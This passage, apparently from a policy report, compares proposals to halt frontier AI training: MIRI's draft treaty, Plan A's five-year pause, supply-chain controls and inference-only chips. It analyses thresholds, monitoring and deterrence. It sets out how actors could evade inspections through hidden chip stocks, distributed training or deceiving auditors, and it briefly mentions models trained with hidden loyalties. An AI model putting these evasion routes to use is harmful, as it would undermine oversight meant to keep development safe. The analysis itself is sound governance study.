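| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |

MIRI's own times are half as long because they assume 8-bit arithmetic.

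The 16-chip limit works well for enforcing the main ban. The largest unmonitored cluster would take two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves time for a whistleblower to come forward or for the project to become pointless. The limit is less useful for enforcing the approval rule, since the same cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in one or two weeks. MIRI's team acknowledged this and thought models of that size had so far appeared harmless.

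The 16-H100 limit fits worst with the ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that threshold in about 146 days, or 73 with 8-bit arithmetic, so a small company could break an outright ban in a few months on unmonitored hardware that it could lawfully own. Sixteen H100s have too little memory to fully retrain the largest open models, but they could retrain many smaller ones. To make this run also take four years, the limit would have to fall to 1.6 H100-equivalents, which would leave states trying to track individual machines.

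Large sites have enough chips to break the training limit quickly, since 100,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in an afternoon. Inspectors there must rely on monitoring what the chips do, and the low cap leaves them little room for error. In the accounting example at the start, inspectors could not explain 500,000 of 10 million chip-days. That gap was acceptable with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be enough for about 17 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out even one run of that size by accounting alone, inspectors would have to explain more than 99.7% of the chip time. The draft's limits on connections between chips are therefore essential, at least until monitoring improves.

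The timetable for finding clusters has a similar weakness. Each deadline falls before the smallest clusters it covers could finish a prohibited training run, but larger ones could finish much sooner. A cluster of 900 chips would need about 26 days, yet under Appendix D, monitoring is not expected to cover every cluster of that size until day 100. The appendix also allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, whereas Article V requires states to consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days. By the drafters' estimate, many states would miss the binding 120-day deadline even if they acted in good faith.

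### Is 16 chips too low?

When MIRI announced the agreement, one reader objected that the limit was too strict. The reader cited an Epoch AI figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training runs, and runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Matching one would take 16 H100s about 1,980 years. The reader suggested allowing 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years to train a comparable model even if better algorithms cut the computation tenfold.

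The drafters want to prevent any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a amount of computation that 64 H100s could complete in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. This cap is 500 times smaller than runs that have already taken place. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for caution because nobody knows how much training computation would produce dangerous abilities. Setting the limit too low would mean giving up useful products, but MIRI believes that setting it too high could be fatal.

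The cap also has to account for improvements in algorithms made before the agreement begins. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's team agreed that 10²⁴ FLOP was below the level they expected to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, so the limits are not based on harm that models of this size have caused. The 16-chip limit is mainly a safeguard in case research continues despite the ban. States could let people keep more chips if they could enforce that ban well, but otherwise even 16 might eventually be too many. The draft allows the CTB to reduce the number, for example to eight, which is the limit the book described as clearly safe.

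### Restricting research

The agreement restricts four kinds of research, each of which could undermine another of its rules:

- **Training methods** that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper to train, would weaken the FLOP limits.
- **Distributed training** could combine many small, unmonitored clusters into a large one.
- **New ways to make AI chips** could create factories outside the supply chain that inspectors monitor.
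- **More powerful or efficient chips** would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would need less electricity.

A division of the CTB would classify research in these areas as either controlled (permitted under monitoring) or banned. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

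Each state would have an agency to advise researchers on the rules, punish violations and take reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in restricted fields, monitor where they work now and place auditors in former AI research organisations. The list of approved training techniques would provide another check, because an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would suggest that someone had done banned research. However, a developer hiding such research would have a strong reason not to submit that code.

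MIRI's team considered this feasible because so few people build frontier models. They estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical. But about 70,000 people attended the main AI conferences, and useful ideas can come from outside the leading companies. The team acknowledged that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect, particularly if they were working on an alternative to today's methods.

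The paper cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar program could help with AI researchers who lost their jobs. However, a nuclear scientist still needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, while an AI researcher could test many new ideas on 16 legal chips.

MIRI's team agreed that banning research is normally a bad idea, but gave three reasons for an exception. First, by the estimate they used, steady improvements in algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, which would also erode ControlAI's thresholds. Second, a sudden advance could reduce the computation needed with little warning. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would be useless.

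These reasons show that a cap on computation would not last by itself, but they do not show that states could enforce a research ban. Even a ban that some researchers evaded would probably slow progress, since most researchers obey the law and depend on salaries, funding and publication. A ban could be difficult to enact in the United States, where limits on teaching and publishing would be challenged under the constitutional right to free speech. The draft cites the "born secret" rule, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen discovers it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it.

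There would also be disputes about where the boundary lies. A method for training a medical model on less data might work just as well for a general-purpose one. Some AI safety research could raise the same problem, and under the agreement the halt can't end until that research succeeds.

### Two vetoes, and what changed from September

The November text revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The FLOP thresholds and the 16-chip limit are the same in both, but the institutions are very different. The September draft would have created an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

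| Subject | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, mostly deciding by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Approving a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency asked for more time | Written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training techniques | No approved list | Only those on an approved list |
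| Restricted AI research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all approaches beyond machine learning | Significant advances towards superintelligence, and work that undermines verification |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consent of both the US and China |
| Amendments | No member state objects | The US and China agree |

The new arrangement is more realistic, since no agreement could work without the two leading countries and neither would readily let other states outvote it. The vetoes make the limits hard to loosen, but equally hard to tighten. If algorithms improved quickly, the head of the CTB could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

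The vetoes are most damaging when China or the United States is itself suspected of a violation. Short-notice inspections require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of one of its own sites. Either could also prevent the council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the September draft, neither could have done this alone.

MIRI's team relied on other safeguards here. Each of the two governments would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the CTB would have to share all its information with both. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If a member had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would not need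 the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

This could be a credible threat against a small country. Between the United States and China, it would mean one nuclear power attacking the other's data centres and trusting it to keep that promise. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to former enemies uniting against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. In that case, they would have little reason to block inspections. But if one stopped believing in the danger, the agreement would give the other few peaceful ways to respond.

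### Could governments abuse the agreement?

The agreement would give governments detailed knowledge of who owns AI chips, what they use them for and what researchers are working on. MIRI's team accepted that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but argued that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might gain unrivalled economic and military power. They also noted that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggested narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

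The reply is persuasive if the alternative is an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. It is weaker if the alternative is a plan such as Belfield's, which would also slow a race but would not require officials to monitor researchers' careers. The November draft made one useful concession by dropping the September draft's plan to track former researchers' whereabouts, though it would still track their employment.

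Shared control would also do little to protect people from their own government. China and the United States could each restrain the other's misuse of the inspection system, but neither would have much reason to defend the other's citizens. Countries outside the council would have to accept amendments they had no vote on, or withdraw. Withdrawal would take 12 months, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment.

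*alignment to evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related concern that authoritarians might take over the project that eventually built superintelligence, because governments would set the terms for resuming development after any shutdown they led. The MIRI agreement carries this risk because its two-member council would decide when to lift the restrictions. The draft suggests waiting for several years of demonstrated success in alignment research and for safeguards against the concentration of power, but it does not set exact conditions.

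### How little it asks of companies

The agreement places nearly all its duties on states, which would have to prevent prohibited activity by anyone in their territory. It contains little about how AI companies should behave, but it would end the business of building ever more capable general models. Companies would need approval for their larger training runs and would have to keep their chips in declared facilities. They might also have to accept auditors, submit new models for testing and let employees report violations despite any confidentiality agreement.

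The agreement does not require developer licences or safety cases, impose a general duty to report accidents, or create liability for harm. A company could keep selling a model trained before the agreement without showing that it was safe. The CTB would test new models mainly to decide whether the limits needed to change. If criminals used an existing model for cyberattacks, countries would have to deal with it under their own laws.

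This follows from the risk MIRI wants to prevent. If no company can build a superintelligence, there is less need to regulate how carefully it would do so. But the approach depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in use. In August 2025, MIRI's team judged that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They warned that if later models could, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked AI systems to do, which would be far more invasive than checking for new training runs. Each more capable model released before the agreement began would make it more likely that such monitoring was needed.

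### Getting there in stages

The September draft advised against smaller first steps that would let AI development continue, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. Appendix C of the November text describes a gradual route, but as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips and developing verification methods. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres. In the third, they would negotiate binding limits and jointly test the verification methods. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages cover work to make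 superintelligence safe and, eventually, its development.

The dialogue the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the published accounts do not mention notice of training runs or reports on data centres.

Gradual steps would let each side test the other's honesty before giving up anything important. But the first two stages would not limit training, chip production or research. MIRI's team warned that during a delay, more chips would spread around the world and governments would have more time to build secret facilities. If the early stages took several years, inspectors would begin the fourth stage with many more chips to find and more capable models already in use.

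## Plan A: declared computing power and audited clusters

Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts and then pause it for five years, whereas the MIRI agreement would halt progress at once. The plan appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence by 2030 if governments did nothing, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. No government has adopted the plan.

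The deal's first aim is to buy time. It would prohibit an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### How the pause would work

The scenario contains two halts. In 2029 the two governments stop the development of new models, while existing ones keep running, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement by the same team, says this halt stops large-scale AI research for about six months. Development then resumes under joint rules until 2035, when the long pause begins.

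*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how the two countries would verify the long pause. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies would train models only in audited clusters, and research would become transparent.

*Introducing Plan A*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers and both countries would help audit the sales, so that chips could be counted. Inspectors would trace older chips through sales records, as under the MIRI agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips.

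The remaining 1.5% could still matter, since that share of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is about 345,000 H100-equivalents. A secret project that held them all could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 85 days at 40% of peak speed. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain. Phones and home computers could be left out of the count, because training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of all those in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret.

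Plan A would divide data centres into two types. Inference centres would run only approved models, while research centres could also train new ones. Technology companies would still own the research centres but would put them on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors would monitor the work.

The team would make nearly all code, methods and experiments public. The models and much of their training data would stay secret, because a stolen model would help criminals and secret projects. Each research centre could therefore send out only about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need 46 days to copy out a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each. A description of a new algorithm could be sent out in less than a second. Finished models would need a much faster link to the inference centres, and that link would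 need its own protection.

The public would keep access to advanced AI throughout the pause. Companies could offer models somewhat behind the frontier for ordinary work without keeping records of what customers did. But they would have to log work in dangerous fields, such as chip-making or research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI systems that did AI research could run only in the research centres.

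Safety research would also continue, and it is the reason for the pause. ITmedia describes 2035 to 2039 as time to develop reliable ways to train honest, altruistic AI and to check that the training has worked. Governments would relax the cap in 2040 only if AI had proved safe, so a real pause might have to last longer than five years. Waiting would be easier to accept then than earlier, because in the scenario AI already does about 85% of all work by 2035.

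### How much time a country would have to respond

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined how long an agreement like this could last if either country might secretly break it. In his main example, one country leads the other by six months. Both stop research that would make AI more capable, so the gap stays at six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it.

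A follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its original lag because it makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and that progress slows as there is less left to learn. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example, so a follower that cheats later can do more research each month. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

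Monitoring has to deter cheating within that time without costing more than the agreement is worth. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times per month that it would expose a country that was cheating. If the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). He gives each government the same illustrative scores:

- *C* = 2.5 if both countries pause
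- *T* = 3.2 for a country that cheats and escapes exposure until it is too late
- *R* = 1.0 if both countries race

Cheating does not pay if *m* is at least ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*. Both countries will accept the agreement only if the cost of monitoring is no more than *C* − *R*, their gain from avoiding a race. Gan sets the cost at 27*m*, so *m* can be no higher than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. The critical window is the shortest response time that satisfies both conditions:

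critical window = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] ÷ [(*C* − *R*) / 27]

= ln(2.2 / 1.5) ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

An agreement can hold only while the follower's catch-up time is at least as long as the critical window plus any time the leader needs to restart. At month 18 of the pause, the follower would need 7.1 months to catch up, so deterrence requires an *m* of 0.054, just below the limit of 0.0556. At month 24, it would need 5.7 months, and the required *m* rises to 0.067, above the limit. Monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for it. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9.

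Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month when the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

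Matching safety research makes the pause safer for both countries, so the agreement is worth more to them and cheating is less tempting.

### What this implies for a five-year pause

Gan's example is a three-year pause, but a five-year pause would also fail the test after month 18.9, with 41 months left. Extending his equations to five years shows that if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last only until about month 37. For it to last almost to the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes.

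Gan chose the scores and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. His example also pauses AI earlier than Plan A does, at the stage where AI can automate the engineering of AI models but has not surpassed human scientists. But whatever the exact numbers, if the gap stays fixed while the computing power available to a cheat grows, the other country has less and less time to respond.

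How fast this happens depends on which chips the cheat uses. A hidden stock cannot grow much if inspectors control new production, so a project that relied on the missing 1.5% would gain little by waiting. A government that secretly used its declared data centres would gain more, but it would have to deceive the auditors there.

Limiting the world's supply of chips would slow both kinds of project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could leave more computing power in the world, making later progress faster and more dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested restricting chips heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A does the reverse, allowing computing power to grow while holding back algorithms.

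Deterrence is also a modest standard for such a dangerous technology. At the start of Gan's pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable would expose only 32% of cheats in time. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require an *m* of 0.19, more than three times the level the two countries would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a country that catches the other cheating does better by racing than by waiting. But Gan's simulation starts from the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% risk of catastrophe from full-speed development, and gives a risk of 80% when both countries race. At that level, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after discovering a violation, so the threat would not deter the follower from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement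 can then hold until month 10.4. Governments that took the danger as seriously as Plan A does could therefore find the pause harder to enforce at first.

Plan A includes another deterrent, "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side's newest data centres would be within the other's reach, so a country that broke the deal could lose the hardware it needed to get ahead. This deterrent, which Gan's game leaves out, would not require the victim of cheating to join a race, but it would depend on confidence that an attack on data centres would not start a wider war.

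### Should research be public or banned?

The MIRI agreement would ban some AI research because better algorithms could make its limits on computing power useless. Plan A's authors share the concern, but they would have governments limit the pace of algorithmic progress and make the research public. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four options, with very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

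| Option | What can leave the research centre | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Nearly everything except models and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers living on site | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing new to leak | None |

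Plan A favours total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. American and Chinese officials would have to decide which abilities were too dangerous and whether a developer's safety case was convincing. If the evidence stayed secret, the only experts who had seen it would work for the companies the officials were trying to regulate. Publication would let academics, rival companies and courts look for mistakes. It would also weaken the incentive to race, since competitors would see any new algorithm immediately. And it would make it hard to train a model with a hidden loyalty to its developer or government.

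The best argument for a ban is that nobody can take back a published discovery. One commenter on the announcement thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and pointed out that the United States has long controlled information about military radar.

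One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if there was enough political will. Another participant saw a problem with the two governments sharing secrets. If no one else knew about a very efficient algorithm, each government could use it without the other finding out.

Much of this dispute depends on whether a breakthrough would require large data centres. One commenter claimed, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, auditors can control most of the experiments that matter, and publishing the results is less dangerous. If small experiments are enough for a breakthrough, a ban could at least delay it, but would be as hard to enforce as the MIRI agreement's limits on research.

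Publication would also shorten the time available to respond to cheating. Plan A is meant to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so that no company or country gains too much power. But Gan finds that countries have less time to respond when they are more alike. A follower six months behind that had as much computing power as the leader, and did not need to copy the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is shorter than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the pause could not begin.

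Openness might compensate by making monitoring cheaper, because many more people could search the research centres' logs for violations. If that halved the cost of monitoring, the critical window would fall to about 3.4 months, and a pause between these two countries could at least start. But the logs would cover only the audited clusters, so a secret project elsewhere could use the published research without appearing in them.

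## Stopping frontier training through the chip supply

Plan A would let the world's computing power keep growing during its pause, and in Gan's model that growth steadily shortens the time a country has to respond to cheating. Two other proposals would restrict the chips themselves. The Pause Button, from 2025, puts controls along the whole supply chain, from chip factories to cloud customers. The hardwired pause, which researchers from Berkeley and other universities proposed in October 2026, relies mainly on factories spending about ten years making AI chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. No government has adopted either proposal.

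### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out a way to stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computation. They describe eleven mechanisms, mostly taken from Scher and Thiergart, and sort them into hardware controls, tracing and law. In their view the system would probably collapse without any one of these groups. Ten of the mechanisms act at particular points in the supply chain:

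| Stage | Mechanism | Group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | Monitoring of key tools and components | Tracing | Expose secret chip factories |
| Factory | Production quotas | Law | Limit how many powerful chips exist |
| Factory | Global supply registry | Tracing | Record output, specifications and sales |
| Sale | Export controls | Law | Limit who can buy chips, and how many |
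| After sale | Chain of custody | Tracing | Show who holds each chip and where |
| In use | FLOP caps | Hardware | Stop a chip at a fixed amount of computation |
| In use | Offline licensing | Hardware | Stop a chip unless an authority renews its allowance |
| In use | Fixed sets | Hardware | Limit how many chips can work together |
| Cloud rental | Customer checks | Tracing | Identify who is renting large amounts of computing power |
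| Finished model | Model locking | Hardware | Encrypt a model so that it runs only with approval |

The eleventh hardware control is a tamper-proof box that holds each chip and a second processor that monitors the chip. It could enforce several of the other controls, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expected it to need several years of research.

Two hardware controls could be ready within about a year, though both are weak. Manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips through a software update, but a skilled owner might tamper with the update or forge a licence. Data centres could link groups of chips with slow cables to create fixed sets. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, so slow cables may soon be little obstacle to a large training run.

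The legal controls have closer precedents. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate demand, and the plan would have governments set similar quotas for AI chips. But a quota only slows the growth in the number of chips. A quota of a million H100-equivalents a year would still allow ten new clusters of 100,000 chips each, and the clusters' owners could train whatever they liked. The Pause Button therefore also needs a compute threshold and a way to enforce it in data centres.

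Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models, regulators could lower that threshold accordingly. This would tie revisions to evidence, which the 2023 compute cap treaty did not do. However, regulators could only learn from models they were able to test.

### How a chip can run a model but not train one

The hardwired pause would control the type of chip as well as the number. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, explained it in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen also wrote an opinion article about it for Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

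During training, chips run data forward through the model, measure the error in the output, then work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. They must keep intermediate results in memory while they do this, then overwrite the parameters. Every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Inference needs only the forward calculation, the parameters stay fixed, and separate copies of a model can run without exchanging data.

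A chip could be designed to run AI models but not train them. It might lack the functions needed for the backward calculation used in training, have connections too slow for a training cluster, or load only models with a regulator's digital signature. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could make them run only approved models.

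The forward and backward calculations consist largely of the same arithmetic, so a chip flexible enough to run many different models might be able to train one slowly, or quickly if someone broke its restrictions. The paper therefore claims only that training a frontier model on these chips would be impractical.

The most secure and least flexible design builds one model into the chip's circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1 from the start-up Taalas, which holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Nobody can overwrite those parameters, but the chip also has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how the model behaves. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and load it onto the chip, so a regulator would have to approve adapters as well as models.

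Frontier models are also much larger. At the same density, a model with 2 trillion parameters would fill 250 of these chips, and the owner would have to replace them all to change the model. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that frequent new models make this kind of chip less attractive today, but a pause would remove much of that problem.

A chip sold for inference may still be able to train models. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes Trillium, Google's sixth-generation chip, as focused on inference, yet Google used it to train Gemini 2.0. An agreement would need a technical test of what a chip can do, and inspectors would have to apply it to each new design before production began.

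### Why production would switch for a decade

The proposal is meant to stop frontier training while keeping the economic benefits of existing models. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and start making inference-only ones. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Holliday suggested a pause of perhaps ten years. The Mint article allows for a longer pause, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

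The switch would also slow down any attempt to break the agreement. Under Plan A or the MIRI agreement, a government that expelled the inspectors would still have data centres full of chips that could train a model, and could start almost at once. After the phase-out, it would first have to manufacture training-capable chips again, which would give other countries time to respond. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, even when the design and production line are ready, and a frontier run would need a great many of them.

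It would also address the cause of the shrinking response time in Gan's model, because a cheater could no longer draw on a growing supply of training hardware. The response time might still shrink somewhat, since AI systems running on inference-only chips could help people find better training methods.

### Registering and checking the existing chips

The old chips would stay in use until factories had made enough replacements. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them, then check that they were running existing models, not training new ones. Fithian thinks registration is feasible because AI chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. For instance, an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports the purchase to the tax authorities because it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

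Tax records work well for tracking companies' chips, but they would do little to reveal state-owned clusters, since governments do not pay tax on their own computers, or the H100s already smuggled into China, since smugglers do not claim deductions for them.

Once authorities had registered the chips, they could configure them to make training difficult and use verification tools to confirm that none was taking place. Fithian conceded that these tools are still in development. He argued that they need not be perfect, because a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. The authors support this with several figures of their own:

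- Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas.
- A model significantly beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.
- China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of advanced chips. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.
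- ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

If Astra's chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would perform between 4 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. If they were as fast as Nvidia's newer B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, the total would be 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁷. These totals are hundreds of times the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors enforcing a hardwired pause could tolerate much larger gaps in their records than inspectors enforcing that cap, at least at first.

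Other researchers agree that the supply chain is concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. The paper concludes that governments could halt production of new chips if necessary, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

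### Which rules would still be needed

If new chips cannot be used to train AI models, authorities no longer need to monitor everything a new data centre does. The rules on chips and training runs would apply in only a few places, but authorities would still need to supervise chip factories and developers.

| Regulated object | While old chips remain | After the phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop making training-capable chips and register those in use | Inspect factories, new designs and exports of chip-making equipment |
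| Facilities | Check that old chips are not training | Check research sites and search for hidden clusters |
| Training runs | Prohibit frontier training everywhere | Supervise any training at research sites |
| Developers | Approve models for use | Approve models and limit monopoly power |

The plan's research sites are optional. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A medical laboratory could train a model of protein structures there, for example. The sites would need the workload monitoring that the switch removes elsewhere. A government that seized a site would also gain a stock of training hardware, though keeping each site well below the size of a frontier cluster would reduce this danger.

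Rules for developers would become more important for limiting market power, because nobody could train a competitor to the approved models. The owners of those models could then raise prices or restrict access. The Mint article acknowledges that they could become "privileged monopolists" without further regulation. Building their models permanently into chips would strengthen that position, because customers would have to replace the hardware to change supplier.

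### Could enough old chips stay hidden?

If inspectors missed as many chips as the AI Futures Project estimates, those missed from Nvidia's 2026 output alone would be equivalent to about 345,000 H100s. That is enough to repeat a run like Astra's on 100,000 chips, even if each of those chips was 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Finding the "vast majority" of chips may therefore not be enough to stop frontier training. The AI Futures Project warns that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

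The owner of those chips would still have to power and connect them. Satellites and electricity data become less useful for detecting data centres below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the owner would need at least 35 sites to keep each one under that size. Training one model across that many sites would once have been very slow, but the DeepMind work suggests that this obstacle is weakening.

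Better algorithms are a more serious problem over ten years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's team assumed, matching a four-to-six-month run on 100,000 chips in the same time would take about 410 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. If the number of chips needed halved only every two years, it would still fall to about 3,100 after ten years.

Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. Still, a ten-year pause can work only if the number of training-capable chips falls faster than the number needed for a dangerous run. The phase-out helps reduce the number of chips, and hidden chips would break down without being replaced. A government could also restrict research, as MIRI proposes.

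*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheat might evade such restrictions by developing a method in a small secret cluster and then using it for a large training run in a monitored data centre. After the phase-out, ordinary data centres would no longer have chips that could do that run. But a cheat whose new method needed only a small secret cluster would not need those data centres.

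### The wait for new chips

Designing the replacement chips could take months to years. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reported that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop. Start-ups usually take longer. According to FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED*, the British company Olix was just over two years old when it said it would finish its first design by the end of 2026 and deliver systems in 2027. These companies' chips are designed to run models cheaply. Designing a chip that a government could not convert for training, and proving this to a rival government, would probably take longer.

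If factories stopped making training-capable chips immediately, few new AI chips would be available until the replacements were ready. If factories kept making them until then, the stock that inspectors had to find would grow quickly. At the rate Epoch AI expected for 2026, Nvidia alone would add about 17 million H100-equivalents in nine months.

The proposal would rely on controls over existing chips during this period. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. The rule would require no new hardware and could start sooner, but it depends entirely on checking that companies obey. Combining it with an immediate halt to chip production would best serve the aims of the pause. Existing chips would keep serving customers, and the cost would fall mainly on chip makers and businesses that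 needed more capacity.

### Could China build its own supply chain?

Fithian argued that no country could easily bring the whole supply chain within its borders. China has tried harder than most and can build the second-best type of lithography machine, but it still needs foreign components. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that the ability to make AI chips at scale is the only critical AI resource in which China meaningfully lags.

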